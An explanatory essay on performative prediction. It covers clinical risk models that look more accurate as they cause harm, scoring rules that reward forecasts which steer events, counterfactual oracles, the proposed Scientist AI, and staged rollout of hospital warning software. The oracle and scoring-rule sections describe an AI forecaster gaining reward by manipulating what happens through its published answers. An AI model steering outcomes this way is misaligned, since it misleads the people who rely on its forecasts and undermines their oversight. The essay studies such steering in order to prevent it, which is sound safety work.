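When a model becomes inaccurate, companies often retrain it on recent data. If θₜ is the current model, the next one, θₜ₊₁, is whichever θ has the lowest average error on D(θₜ), the data that results from using θₜ. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data that results from its own use. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast to show that the stable and optimal models can differ.

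Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecasts of the chance that each share in a group will rise that week. If the forecast is 50 percent, each share has a 70 percent chance of rising. Some readers buy when the forecast is high, so each percentage point above 50 raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A model that has learned the 70 percent figure publishes it, and the true chance becomes 74 percent. After retraining, the model publishes 74 percent, and the true chance becomes 74.8 percent. Repeated retraining settles at 75 percent, where the forecast and the true chance agree.

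That model is stable but not optimal. If p is the forecast and q is the true chance, the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

A forecast of 75 percent has an error of 0.1875. A forecast of about 83 percent raises the true chance to only about 77 percent, so it is off by almost seven points, yet its error is lower, at 0.1833. This is because the higher forecast makes the shares more likely to rise, and events are easier to predict when their probability is close to 0 or 100 percent. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error here, so an optimal model can still be bad for the people who rely on it.

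Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the error function has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may keep changing the model forever. Retraining can also settle on a poor model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it settles on the one with the highest performative risk.

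### A harmful model that looks better

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) study models that predict patients' outcomes and then guide their treatment. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the earlier treatment policy, and self-fulfilling if its discrimination stays the same or improves once doctors use it. A harmful self-fulfilling prophecy meets both definitions.

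Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, and the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients for the same illness. Six months later, 60 patients in group A and 90 in group B are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 60 and 90 percent. The treatment has severe side effects, so doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook and stop treating group A. Of the next 100 patients in group A, only 20 survive.

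| | Prediction | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 60% | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors in group B | 90% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Total deaths | | 50 | 90 |
| AUC | | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Before the doctors used the model, 150 patients survived and 50 died, which makes 7,500 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 90 × 40 = 3,600 pairs, the survivor came from group B and the other patient from group A, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 3,300 pairs, both patients came from the same group and had the same score, and each of these ties counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC was therefore (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. After the doctors used the model, there were 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs, of which the model ranked 7,200 correctly and tied 2,500, so the AUC was (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900, or about 0.85.

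The 40 extra deaths improve the model's result because they widen the gap between the groups. The model correctly predicted how group A would do with treatment, but the doctors wrongly concluded that treatment wasn't worthwhile for these patients, when it tripled their survival. At a follow rate of 50 percent, there would be 20 extra deaths instead of 40, and the AUC would still rise, to 0.77.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also give a hypothetical example, but theirs draws on real medicine. A cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. These patients tend to have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong patients. Doctors already use a similar rule for small-cell lung cancer, with the Manchester score helping them avoid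 overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

The formal results cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and treatment doesn't reduce anyone's chances of a good outcome, the model is always self-fulfilling. The model is harmful if it leads doctors to stop treating a group that benefits or start treating a group that the treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on old records, so even excellent test results on those records can't show that it is safe to use.

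In this setting, a change in AUC shows whether the model did harm, but only to someone who knows how doctors treated patients before and after the model was introduced.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
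| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens. Only one group's treatment has changed, so either outcomes improved in the group with the better outlook or they worsened in the other group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for examining models that hospitals have already introduced without proper evaluation, and don't recommend it for testing new ones.

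### What calibration reveals

Calibration compares predicted rates with actual ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 60 percent of the patients it gives a 60 percent chance of survival will survive. In the example, the model predicts 60 percent survival for group A but only 20 percent survive, so a calibration check reveals a problem that the AUC does not show. Hospitals assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

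Good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then in each group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to survival. A model that improves treatment must therefore lose some calibration, because fewer patients die than it predicted.

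"No difference" here means no difference on average within a group. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would survive with treatment, and withholding it saves ten who would have died of side effects but kills ten others. Survival stays at 60 percent and the model stays calibrated, although 20 patients have a different outcome. Chance can also hide small changes. If the true survival rate is 60 percent, the observed rate in a group of 100 will usually fall between 50 and 70 percent, so a hospital could easily miss a real drop to 55 percent.

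Retraining removes the warning. If the hospital retrains its model on the new records, the model predicts 20 percent survival for group A and 90 percent for group B, and is now perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.85. Doctors see an even worse outlook for group A and continue to withhold treatment, so the next 100 patients also have 20 percent survival. The model is performatively stable, and its predictions will match every later batch of data. To notice the harm, someone has to compare these patients with those the hospital treated before it had the model.

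### A warning that works and looks wrong

The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model because it helped prevent what it predicted. Suppose the hospital's warning software labels 100 patients high risk and 100 low risk. Without extra care, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would decline, which gives the software an AUC of 0.70. Doctors respond by treating the high-risk patients early, and only 10 of them decline. The software has helped prevent 30 declines, but its AUC is now 0.50, no better than guessing, and 90 of its 100 warnings look like false alarms. If early treatment worked even better and only 5 high-risk patients declined, the AUC would fall to 0.41.

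Retraining makes this worse. In the new records, 10 percent of patients in each group decline, so the retrained model stops issuing warnings. Doctors then stop treating the high-risk patients early, and 40 of them decline. The next round of retraining brings the warnings back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely because a small change in the score across the alert threshold causes a large change in treatment. In these two examples, retraining preserves the harmful model but not the useful one.

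Public health has the same problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast of an epidemic can prompt measures that slow the disease, making the forecast look wrong. Such a success is often hard to tell from an ordinary error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that widely used models, such as the sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals installed, may have scored poorly in tests partly because their alerts helped patients. Nobody can check this from the scores alone, and the sepsis model may simply have been bad.

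A model that predicted each patient's outcome both with and without treatment would help. For group A in the earlier example, it would give 60 percent with treatment and 20 percent without, so doctors would see that treatment was worth giving. But the hospital's old records can't supply the figure for untreated patients because everyone in them received treatment. The hospital would need results from a trial, or records from places where similar patients went untreated for reasons unrelated to their health.

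The most reliable test is a randomised trial in which some doctors have the model and others do not. It compares patients' outcomes directly, so a misleading AUC doesn't matter. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that introducing a model is an intervention on patients, and that monitoring the model's performance alone is not enough. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that US and European medical regulators had in mind still centred on predictive performance.

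### Can training reward steering?

In the hospital examples, training didn't reward the models for changing anyone's treatment, because they learned from old records that no prediction could alter. Developers create a reward for steering when they use results from after deployment to choose or adjust a model. If a hospital tried the two models above on different wards and kept the one with the higher AUC, it would keep the one that led to 40 deaths and discard the one that prevented 30 declines, even if nobody intended this.

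A more capable system might learn to exploit such a reward. Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. Squared error is one example. The guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the event, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it can. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is then

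p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast comes true when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the honest answers. The formula gives the following errors for some example forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
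| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same error, so the scoring rule doesn't favor the 10 percent forecast, even though it makes a bank run much less likely. The forecast with the lowest error is a dishonest one. It says a run is certain, when announcing this makes a run about 95 percent likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, has cases where the only honest forecast isn't the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For events with two possible outcomes, they could design scoring rules that made the error as small as they liked, provided the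 forecast's influence was limited. They also prove that this approach fails for more than two outcomes.

Developers can remove the reward for dishonesty by training the forecaster as though its forecast had no influence, as ordinary retraining does. This leads to a fixed point, or close to one, but not necessarily a good one. In the bank example, repeated retraining ends at 10 percent if it starts from a forecast of 55 percent, and at 90 percent if it starts from 65. Both final forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but in the second case the bank probably fails.

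### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. In Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the proposed remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which developers score only on answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that will become known later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which stays hidden at first.
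3. With a small probability, a random "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value and scores the answer against it.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, and an unread answer can't influence the company, so the best-scoring answer is the profit expected if the oracle had said nothing. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a diagram of causes and effects, in which no path leads from the real world's reaction to the oracle's reward.

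Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. If people read it, the company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. After training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network would forecast 6, and publishing that would raise the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids self-fulfilling forecasts but gives up accuracy on the forecasts people read.

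That makes the answer less useful to investors, but it suits a warning system, because doctors need to know what will happen to a patient if nobody acts. If the hospital trained its software only on patients whose scores nobody saw, the software would keep giving high-risk patients a 40 percent chance of decline, and it would not alternate between warning and not warning. A hospital can collect records of such patients by hiding some alerts at random, but in the earlier example, hiding ten high-risk warnings would lead to about three more declines.

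The design also limits what people can ask. A question about whether a treatment will work makes sense only if someone tries the treatment even when the answer is erased, because otherwise there is no outcome to score the answer against. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle's best answer would then account for the second's influence, and together the two could support a self-fulfilling forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world, so no real answers are wasted, but this depends on the model being accurate.

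A more basic limitation is that an answer can do harm even if training never rewarded harm. The model that predicted 60 percent survival for group A was trained only on patients whose doctors had never seen its predictions. It gave the answer a counterfactual oracle would give, and 40 more patients died. Removing the reward for steering protects against a system that manipulates its readers, but readers can still misunderstand an honest answer.

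### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part of this "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain its data. Another would answer questions with probabilities, averaging over the theories and giving more weight to those with better support. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an AI agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

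Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system would still influence the world through its users, and might face a choice between several self-fulfilling answers. They propose several safeguards. Training would use a fixed set of data, so a prediction could not improve its score by changing events. Each question would have only one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. The system would keep no memory between questions, making a long plan harder to carry out. Users could also ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately.

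That last safeguard has a gap when the data rule out the condition a question assumes. The probability of an event under some condition is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer is consistent with the definition. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the guardrail reject questions whose conditions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

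Another objection is that one of the system's theories might contain a hidden agenda while still explaining the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system would favour short theories, because each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely initially, and a complicated agenda would need many more bits. The argument is reasonable for an ideal calculation, but a real neural network only approximates that calculation, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

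*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more mathematical paper, addresses the approximation by requiring training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, because of those effects. This would rule out the hospital's choice of the model with the higher AUC. The training data would also distinguish established facts from things people have said, so that the system learns to explain human goals and falsehoods instead of imitating them.

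The paper treats publishing an answer as an action with consequences. An answer q to a question is consistent if

q = the predicted probability, given that the system publishes q

In the bank example, 10, 60 and 90 percent all satisfy this. Ordinary software around the predictor, not the predictor itself, would choose among them using explicit rules that people can inspect. It could pick 10 percent because that is the safest. The choice still steers events, but people can see what made it and why.

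Bengio and colleagues use a number that moves up or down by one at each step to show what consequence-invariance prevents. If a predictor forecasts a probability between 25 and 75 percent that the number will go up, that forecast becomes the true probability. The predictor can therefore steer the number towards 10 and still be accurate, by forecasting 75 percent when the number is below 10 and 25 percent when it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it pushes the number up from 5, it must push it down equally hard from −5, so it can't hold the number at 10. The protection is incomplete even in this simple case, because the predictor could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image.

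The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar error before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false safety judgments that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. They don't measure either number, and their paper specifies requirements for the system but doesn't give a complete method for building it. The theorem is a reason to pursue the design, but it can't yet show that any particular system is safe.

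The theorem also does not cover misuse, planted instructions, honest errors or the safety of agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent checks and controls on the whole system.

Consequence-invariance applies to one round of training at a time. Developers may add outcomes from after deployment to the next round's data. The hospital did this, and its retrained model learned that only 20 percent of group A survived. A good predictor could infer that the rest died for lack of treatment, but only if the records show who received treatment.

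The guardrail could in principle prevent those deaths. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares the risk of harm from publishing it with the risk from withholding it. For group A, publishing the 60 percent figure raises the chance of death from 40 to 80 percent, which multiplies the odds by six. The guardrail would withhold the figure if it could predict this increase, but that would require predicting that doctors would stop treating these patients and that many of them would die without treatment. The hospital's original records contain neither fact, since every patient in them received treatment and no doctor had seen the model's predictions.

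## Introducing a hospital warning system in stages

A hospital can't tell from old records whether its warning software will help patients, because the staff who treated the patients in those records never saw its warnings. The hospital can find out with less risk by increasing the software's influence in steps. It first limits what the software may do, then runs it without showing staff the warnings, and then shows the warnings on some wards but not others.

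### Writing the permissions

Many hospitals let programs reach patient records through FHIR, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7. FHIR sorts a record into entry types, such as Observation for measurements and MedicationRequest for drug orders. A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, defines permission codes called scopes. One example in HL7's *SMART App Launch* is *patient/Observation.rs*, which combines the prefix *patient*, the entry type *Observation* and the letters *rs*.

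The prefix *patient/* is for a program that deals with one patient, *user/* is for one that acts for a logged-in user, and *system/* is for a background service, according to Study Corner, a teaching site. The letters stand for create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s). As Wasatch's *Scopes Reference* explains, r lets a program open a single entry by its identifier, while s lets it look for entries that match a query. Searching can reveal more, because it can let a program find every patient with a positive pregnancy test.

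An older version of the codes had only "read" and "write". Medplum, a health-record platform, treats the old "write" as c, u and d together. On a server that supports only the old codes, software allowed to add a score is therefore also allowed to delete one. The hospital should check which version its server supports.

The warning software needs these scopes:

| Scope | What it permits | Why the software needs it |
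|---|---|---|
| *system/Encounter.rs* | Finding and reading hospital stays | To know who is on which ward |
| *system/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs* | Finding and reading heart rate, blood pressure and similar measurements | To calculate the score |
| *system/Observation.rs?category=laboratory* | Finding and reading test results | To calculate the score |
| *system/DocumentReference.rs* | Finding documents in the record | To locate nurses' notes |
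| *system/Binary.r* | Opening a file by its identifier | To read the text of those notes |
| *system/RiskAssessment.c* | Adding a risk score | To deliver the result |

The list of scopes contains no u (update) or d (delete), so the software can correct a wrong score only by adding a new one, and the wrong score stays on record. The list also has no scope for MedicationRequest, so the server would reject a drug order. A separate program that the hospital controls checks each new score and alerts the ward when the score is high. The hospital can then change the threshold or turn off the alerts without changing the model.

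Scopes grant access to whole entries, so permission to read a patient's date of birth would also expose the name and address. If the model needs the patient's age, another program can supply only that. The *system/* prefix doesn't limit the software to ward patients, so the hospital has to set that limit on the server. A vendor may ask for a wildcard scope, which covers every type of entry, to save work during installation, but the hospital should refuse.

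Permission to write can also reveal information. A program can ask a server to change part of an entry only if a certain field has a certain value, and a refusal reveals that the value is different. Medplum therefore requires read permission (r) for such partial changes. It also requires search permission (s) for requests that create an entry only if no matching one exists.

### Running in silence

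In a silent trial, the software scores real patients, but nobody who could act on the scores sees them. The hospital can enforce this by withholding the *system/RiskAssessment.c* permission and having the software write to a log outside the patient records. Keeping the scores hidden then doesn't depend on a display setting that somebody might change.

Live data is usually messier than old records. A stored blood test may show when a nurse took the sample rather than when the result reached the ward 90 minutes later. A model that seemed to give four hours' warning on old records would give only two and a half on the ward. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends using this stage to check whether inputs arrive reliably, how much data is missing, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. In *Artificial Intelligence,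 in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also recommend using it to choose thresholds and check that the system is fair to local patients.

Staff may get more false alerts than they expect. If the software scores 400 patients every hour and 0.5 percent of scores trigger a false alert, they would get 48 a day.

A silent trial is also the hospital's best chance to measure accuracy, because hidden scores can't change the outcomes they predict. Ordinary care still prevents some declines, so a few correct warnings will look false. The trial must run long enough to include a useful number of declines. If 3 percent of patients decline, the hospital needs about 3,300 patients to observe 100 declines. If the software flags 70 of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is about 60 to 78 percent.

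Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts whether a heart patient will stay longer than three days. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, report that the model was right 88 percent of the time on stored test data but 77.6 percent over the 1,052 admissions in the six-month trial. The error rate almost doubled, though they call the two results consistent. The model made roughly 236 wrong predictions instead of the 126 that the test data implied, so a hospital that planned its beds around the test result would have been badly prepared.

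Silent trials can also help a hospital choose settings. Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester ran software silently on 13,802 chest X-rays to decide which of the software's findings should move a patient up the queue for possible lung cancer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) compared three lists of findings.

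| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays prioritised | Share of known cancers detected | Estimated cancers not prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,490 | 90.8% | 13 |
| 32 | 2,987 | 95.9% | 6 |
| 41 | 5,234 | 97.3% | 4 |

The trusts chose 32 findings. Using 41 would have prioritised 2,247 more X-rays to catch about two more cancers. The silent period was too short to show who had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues took the detection rates from 1,282 older X-rays of confirmed cases and assumed that 1 percent of the new patients had a detectable cancer. The older set left out cancers that the original radiology report had missed, so the software's true detection rate may be lower.

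Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The studies differed in what they called silent trials, why they ran them and what they reported. Almost all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site found, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to human factors, such as how staff would use the system. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Tikhomirov says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

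The hospital can learn something about human factors even when no clinician sees the output, though neglecting them at this stage is understandable. It can show nurses a sample of warnings about patients who have already gone home and ask what they would have done. Their answers may reveal a confusing display or a warning that goes to the wrong person, but they won't show what a tired nurse with eight patients would do. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise cautions that a silent trial can't directly show whether a tool saves staff time.

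### Showing warnings on some wards

The hospital next shows warnings on a randomly chosen half of its wards. The software keeps running silently on the other half, so the hospital can compare flagged patients in the two groups. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged patients receive antibiotics within three hours where staff see the warnings, and 18 of every 100 where they don't. The warnings then led to about 12 extra courses of antibiotics per 100 flagged patients. For transfers and deaths, the hospital should compare all patients, flagged or not, since staff may neglect those without a warning.

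This comparison measures the influence that the noninterference formula leaves out. The wards where warnings are hidden show roughly what staff would do if the output channel were closed.

Randomising by patient gives more precise results, but nurses on a shared ward may learn from the warnings they see, as the Nairobi clinicians apparently did, and also change how they treat patients whose warnings are hidden. They may also assume that a patient without a visible warning is safe when the trial is hiding one. Randomising by ward reduces both problems, provided staff on wards where warnings are hidden know that they won't get any.

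The price is a loss of precision, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike patients on one ward are. With 20 wards of 500 patients and ρ = 0.01, the divisor is 5.99. The 10,000 patients then provide about as much information as 1,670 patients randomised individually.

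### What controlled trials have found

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial of CONCERN, a model that estimates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write. The trial randomised 74 hospital units and covered 60,893 hospital stays. On 37 of the units, staff saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated every hour.

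On units with the icon, 181 patients died in 33,024 stays, compared with 265 in 27,869 on units without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower with the icon (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 47 percent). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9 percent more likely, perhaps because staff acted sooner. A hospital would have been wrong to treat the extra transfers as a sign of failure.

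The unadjusted death rates were 0.55 percent in units with the icon and 0.95 percent in units without it, from which NEJM Journal Watch calculates that the system prevented one death for every 250 patients. That probably slightly overstates the benefit, because twelve of the units without the icon were intensive care units, compared with nine of those with it, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The adjusted result allows for this difference and implies one death prevented for about every 295 patients.

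The trial also counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out patients who died after an unplanned transfer. Showing the icon could therefore have moved some deaths out of the count. For their size, the units with the icon had about 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than expected. Even if all 58 of those patients had died, most of the reduction would remain. This is only a rough check, but it suggests the benefit is real.

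The other large trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule instead of a learned model. The rule triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs of possible sepsis: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which took place in five Saudi hospitals. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert first ran silently on all 45 wards, and the researchers planned to switch it on for five randomly chosen wards every two months.

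Visible alerts changed what staff did. Critical Care Reviews reports that 14.4 percent of flagged patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8 percent when it was hidden. The share given new antibiotics during their stay rose from 72.2 to 80.8 percent. The results for all 60,055 patients are harder to interpret.

| Outcome | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | After adjustment |
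|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | No clear difference |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |

The unadjusted death rates were almost identical, and the benefit appears only after adjustment. Adjustment was necessary because wards switched to visible alerts as the trial went on, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. On admission, 11.8 percent of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. If the statistical model adjusted incorrectly for the pandemic, its estimate of the alert's effect is also wrong. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for never discussing how small the absolute difference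 was. The extra prescriptions may have caused the rise in *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger.

CONCERN is the stronger evidence that a warning system can save lives, because it compared two groups over the same period. SCREEN shows convincingly that alerts change treatment, but leaves more doubt about whether they help patients.

Studies without a hidden group are weaker still. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the hospitals introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available risk score. The hospitals also trained their staff and set up automatic calls to emergency teams, so nobody can tell how much the score contributed. *Digital innovation in healthcare* shows how such comparisons can mislead. The odds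 of death fell in three groups of English hospitals after they introduced sepsis screening tools, but the fall was significant in only two of the groups once researchers allowed for trends that had started earlier.

A hospital that can't randomise can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 0.60, patients who score 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike, but only those at 0.61 trigger an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method and found that the share of patients who needed an escalation in care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The result applies only to patients near the threshold, so it doesn't establish whether alerts help the sickest.

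### Is it right to hide a warning?

During a randomised trial, the system may log a correct warning about a patient who then dies on a ward where the warning was hidden from staff. If CONCERN's adjusted result is right, showing the icon on every unit would have prevented about 94 of the 265 deaths on the units without it.

But nobody knew that beforehand. Patients on those units received the usual care, and the hospitals used the same rules for responding to deteriorating patients in both groups. SCREEN suggests that warnings can also do harm, so a hospital that skips the trial and shows them to everyone exposes more patients to that risk and learns less from it.

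Waiving patient consent, as the ethics boards at both CONCERN sites did, is harder to defend. Asking every patient would probably have made a trial of this size impossible, and a display for a whole ward is hard to turn off for one person. Still, patients have an interest in knowing that a trial affects their care, and a hospital can at least put up notices and publish the results.

The case for hiding warnings also weakens as evidence accumulates, so a hospital installing CONCERN on similar wards has less reason to hide them than one testing a new model. If the hospital can train only a few wards at a time, it can choose their order at random, as SCREEN did. Some patients would have to wait whatever order it chose.

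Nobody should watch the hidden scores as they arrive, because a researcher who sees a score of 0.95 would have to either intervene or leave a patient in danger. An independent committee should compare the groups at planned intervals and end the trial early if one is clearly doing worse. The hospital could also show the most extreme warnings on every ward and randomise only the rest, but then it couldn't measure how much the extreme warnings help.

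### Criteria for each stage

The hospital should write its criteria before it sees any results, because a team that has spent two years on a system will find reasons to continue. The example hospital might use these:

| Stage | Move forward if | Stop or return to silence if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The log covers at least 100 declines and the software flagged at least 70 percent of them; wards would get no more than two false alerts a day each; 95 percent of scores used complete data | The software flags fewer than half of the declines, or reads records it doesn't need |
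| Warnings on half the wards | The planned number of patients have completed their stays; doctors reach flagged patients sooner; the committee finds no sign of harm | The committee finds clear harm, or a warning appears in the wrong patient's record |
| Warnings on all wards | Any new permission goes through the earlier stages first | The model changes, an important data feed fails, or staff ignore most correct warnings |

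The hospital should also apply the detection target to each main group of patients, since a good average can hide poor results for older people or a minority.

A trial that finds no sign of harm may still have missed a rise in deaths. In the example with 20 wards and 10,000 patients, if 3 percent of patients die, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in death rates between the two halves would extend about 1.6 percentage points either way. The trial could easily miss a rise from 3 to 4 percent. A single hospital should therefore judge its own trial mainly on treatment and delays, and pool its results on deaths with other hospitals.

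The table doesn't list a fall in AUC as a reason to withdraw the software from general use, because successful warnings can lower AUC. Failed data feeds and ignored warnings are easier to interpret. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises hospitals to consider repeating their validation after changing the model, prompts, data sources or permissions.

Each criterion also needs a named person who can act on it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to corrective steps. It also found little direct evidence from systems in live use, so a hospital has no proven set of thresholds to copy.

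To return the software to silent operation, the hospital turns off the alert program and withdraws *system/RiskAssessment.c*. The software can keep reading and logging, which helps engineers find the fault. If the fault is that it reads too much, the hospital must also withdraw the read scopes. The hospital should also cancel any credential the server issued earlier, because it may keep its old scopes until it expires.

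Staff have to know at once when the warnings stop, or they may take a screen without warnings to mean that their patients are well. Before the system shows any warnings, the hospital should rehearse turning them off on one ward and time how long it takes every nurse on the shift to find out.

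## When the law treats advice as a decision

A company may have to satisfy a regulator before it sells warning software to a hospital. How strict the rules are often depends on whether the software makes a decision or only informs one. Under US medical device law, the distinction depends largely on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under the EU's AI Act, it depends on the task the provider built the software for, and under EU data protection law, on how heavily people rely on the result.

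### Software a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose current version dates from January 29, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for the exemption. The software must meet all of them:

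1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

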